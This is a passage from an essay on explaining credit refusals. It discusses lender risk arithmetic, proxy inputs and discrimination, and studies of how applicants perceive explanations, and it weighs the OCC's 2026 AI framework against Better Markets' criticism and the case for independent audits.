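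The case also shows why a lender should prepare reasons for low credit limits as well as refusals. Hansson's wife got a card with a low limit, and such an approval often doesn't require an adverse action notice. The finding of no discrimination also doesn't settle whether the bank's factors were fair. A woman may have a thin credit file because the household's accounts were in her husband's name for decades. The thin file may predict default across all applicants but still be weak evidence of whether she would repay.

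### Whether a predictive reason is an acceptable one

The lender's case starts with what a loan costs. Suppose a repaid loan of the cook's size earns the lender $1,500, and a default costs it $6,000. If p is the chance of default, the lender breaks even when

$$(1-p)\times 1{,}500 = p\times 6{,}000, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 20\%$$

This gives the officer a justification for the limit. At a 34% risk, the lender would expect to lose about $1,050 on the cook's loan. The lender can also argue that any input that improves the estimate helps borrowers as a whole, because better estimates mean fewer bad loans and fewer mistaken refusals. FinRegLab thinks more accurate models could give millions more people access to credit, particularly those whom traditional data describe poorly, a group that includes disproportionate numbers of Black, Hispanic and lower-income Americans.

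The applicant can reply that the estimate describes a group of people who resemble him in the data, and that he may differ from them in a way the lender could easily have checked. For example, people desperate for money tend to apply to many lenders, so a high number of credit inquiries may well predict default. But someone who is comparing offers can have just as many inquiries. PwC Legal notes that SCHUFA's earlier scoring penalised people who compared offers, and that the new score addresses this.

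A lender can often tell the two groups apart, for instance by counting all inquiries for the same kind of loan within a few weeks as one. Asking why an input should be related to repayment can therefore lead to a better input. A lender that is satisfied with any correlation has less reason to look for a better input.

American law doesn't clearly require lenders to make this connection. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a notice must name a specific input that the lender considered, but it need not state how or why the input counted against the applicant. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues from the history of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act that the explanation must relate to the applicant's creditworthiness (NCLC, 2024). This is hard to accept as a reading of the present rules because, under the official commentary, lenders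 should disclose a true reason even when the applicant can't see the connection. The argument is much more convincing as a standard for a good explanation.

Using an input that seems unrelated to money also risks discrimination, because the input may predict default only by standing in for race, sex or another characteristic the lender must not use. For this reason, according to LexBlog's summary of a special report, the CFPB was sceptical of data that don't directly concern financial behaviour.

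The bank might find that customers of a certain e-mail provider default more often. Before counting this against the courier, it should check whether the pattern persists among people with similar incomes and debts. If it disappears, the bank can use income and debt instead and give him a reason that makes sense. If it persists, the bank should test whether the choice of provider reflects a protected characteristic and how much accuracy the model would lose without this information. The bank shouldn't refuse people on grounds that no officer could defend to them just to make the model slightly more accurate.

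It is fair to expect more justification for a credit refusal than for a drug, although a lender might borrow Alex John London's comparison with drugs to object that this standard is too strict. A patient takes a drug for her own benefit and can decline it, while a refused applicant is left worse off by a decision that mainly protects the lender.

### How people react to different explanations

*"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four kinds of explanation by asking people to imagine being judged by an algorithm, in situations that included a loan application. The explanations described how much each input counted, what would have changed the result, a similar past case, or how people in the same demographic groups had fared.

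The kind of explanation clearly affected how just participants thought a decision was only when they could compare several kinds. A real applicant normally gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with. Some participants objected to judging anyone by statistics about other people, and better wording is unlikely to satisfy them.

In *"There Is Not Enough Information"*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) varied how much information people received about an automated loan decision. This affected whether people felt adequately informed, and those who did tended to trust the system more. In their comments, participants asked for explanations that were consistent, showed whether each input counted for or against the applicant, and suggested something they could do. The cook's letter does not show which way each input counted or suggest anything the cook could do.

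The refusal itself may affect an applicant's sense of fairness more than any explanation of it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment that compared five kinds of explanation, one of which reported the findings of an audit. Explanations generally helped people understand the decision, but their view of its fairness depended more on whether it had gone in their favour.

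So an officer shouldn't expect a good explanation to make a refused applicant happy. A lender also shouldn't choose its letters by asking applicants how fair the letters seem, because a vague, friendly one might score well. It would be more useful to test what people can do with each version. A lender could show volunteers the cook's file with someone else's car loan in it, give half of them the four standard phrases and the other half the detailed letter, and count how many in each group find the mistake.

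### The dispute over the OCC's guidance

Much of this depends on whether anyone outside the lender checks the reasons it gives. On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI (OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026)). The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses.

The framework is less relevant to the cook's case than its title suggests. OCC (2026) says in a footnote that models that are neither generative nor "agentic" (able to take actions on their own) remain under the model-risk guidance of April 2026, which therefore covers an ordinary scoring model. The new framework is more relevant when a language model reads the cook's documents, drafts his letter or makes the decision.

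According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), examiners can rate an AI system partly by whether they can trace its output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice. Real-time credit decisions are in the highest of four risk levels, and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second. The OCC states that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations.

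Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the OCC's framework on 23 November. In NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), it objects that the OCC ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, who directs its AI work, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal could claim its processes are credible. His colleague Phillip Basil added that the framework fails to make boards and senior managers ultimately responsible for the risks. A week earlier, the group had called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI.

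The claim about unexplained refusals is overstated, because Regulation B already requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, whatever kind of model they use, and the framework refers to that duty. Better Markets has a stronger point about enforcement, since the framework sets no binding standards and Steptoe notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves.

Regulators have also withdrawn older guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) records that the April text replaced, among other documents, the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. In an August submission to Democrats in Congress, Better Markets (2026) had already complained that the CFPB had withdrawn its guidance on adverse action notices and AI. Meanwhile, the OCC expects harder cases. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance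 Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report saying that banks may expand their use of generative AI for "material financial decisions" and listing lack of explainability among the challenges.

The OCC can reasonably answer that detailed rules would soon be out of date and that examiners need room to treat small banks differently from large ones. These are fair arguments against prescribing a particular explanation method, but the OCC could still require banks to show that the reasons in their letters are true, which they can do with any method.

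Independent audits would probably help applicants more than the other thing Better Markets asks for, because applicants already have a right to reasons but can't check them. An auditor with access to the lender's model could rerun the cook's application with lower card balances and discover within minutes that his letter had left out a reason for the refusal.
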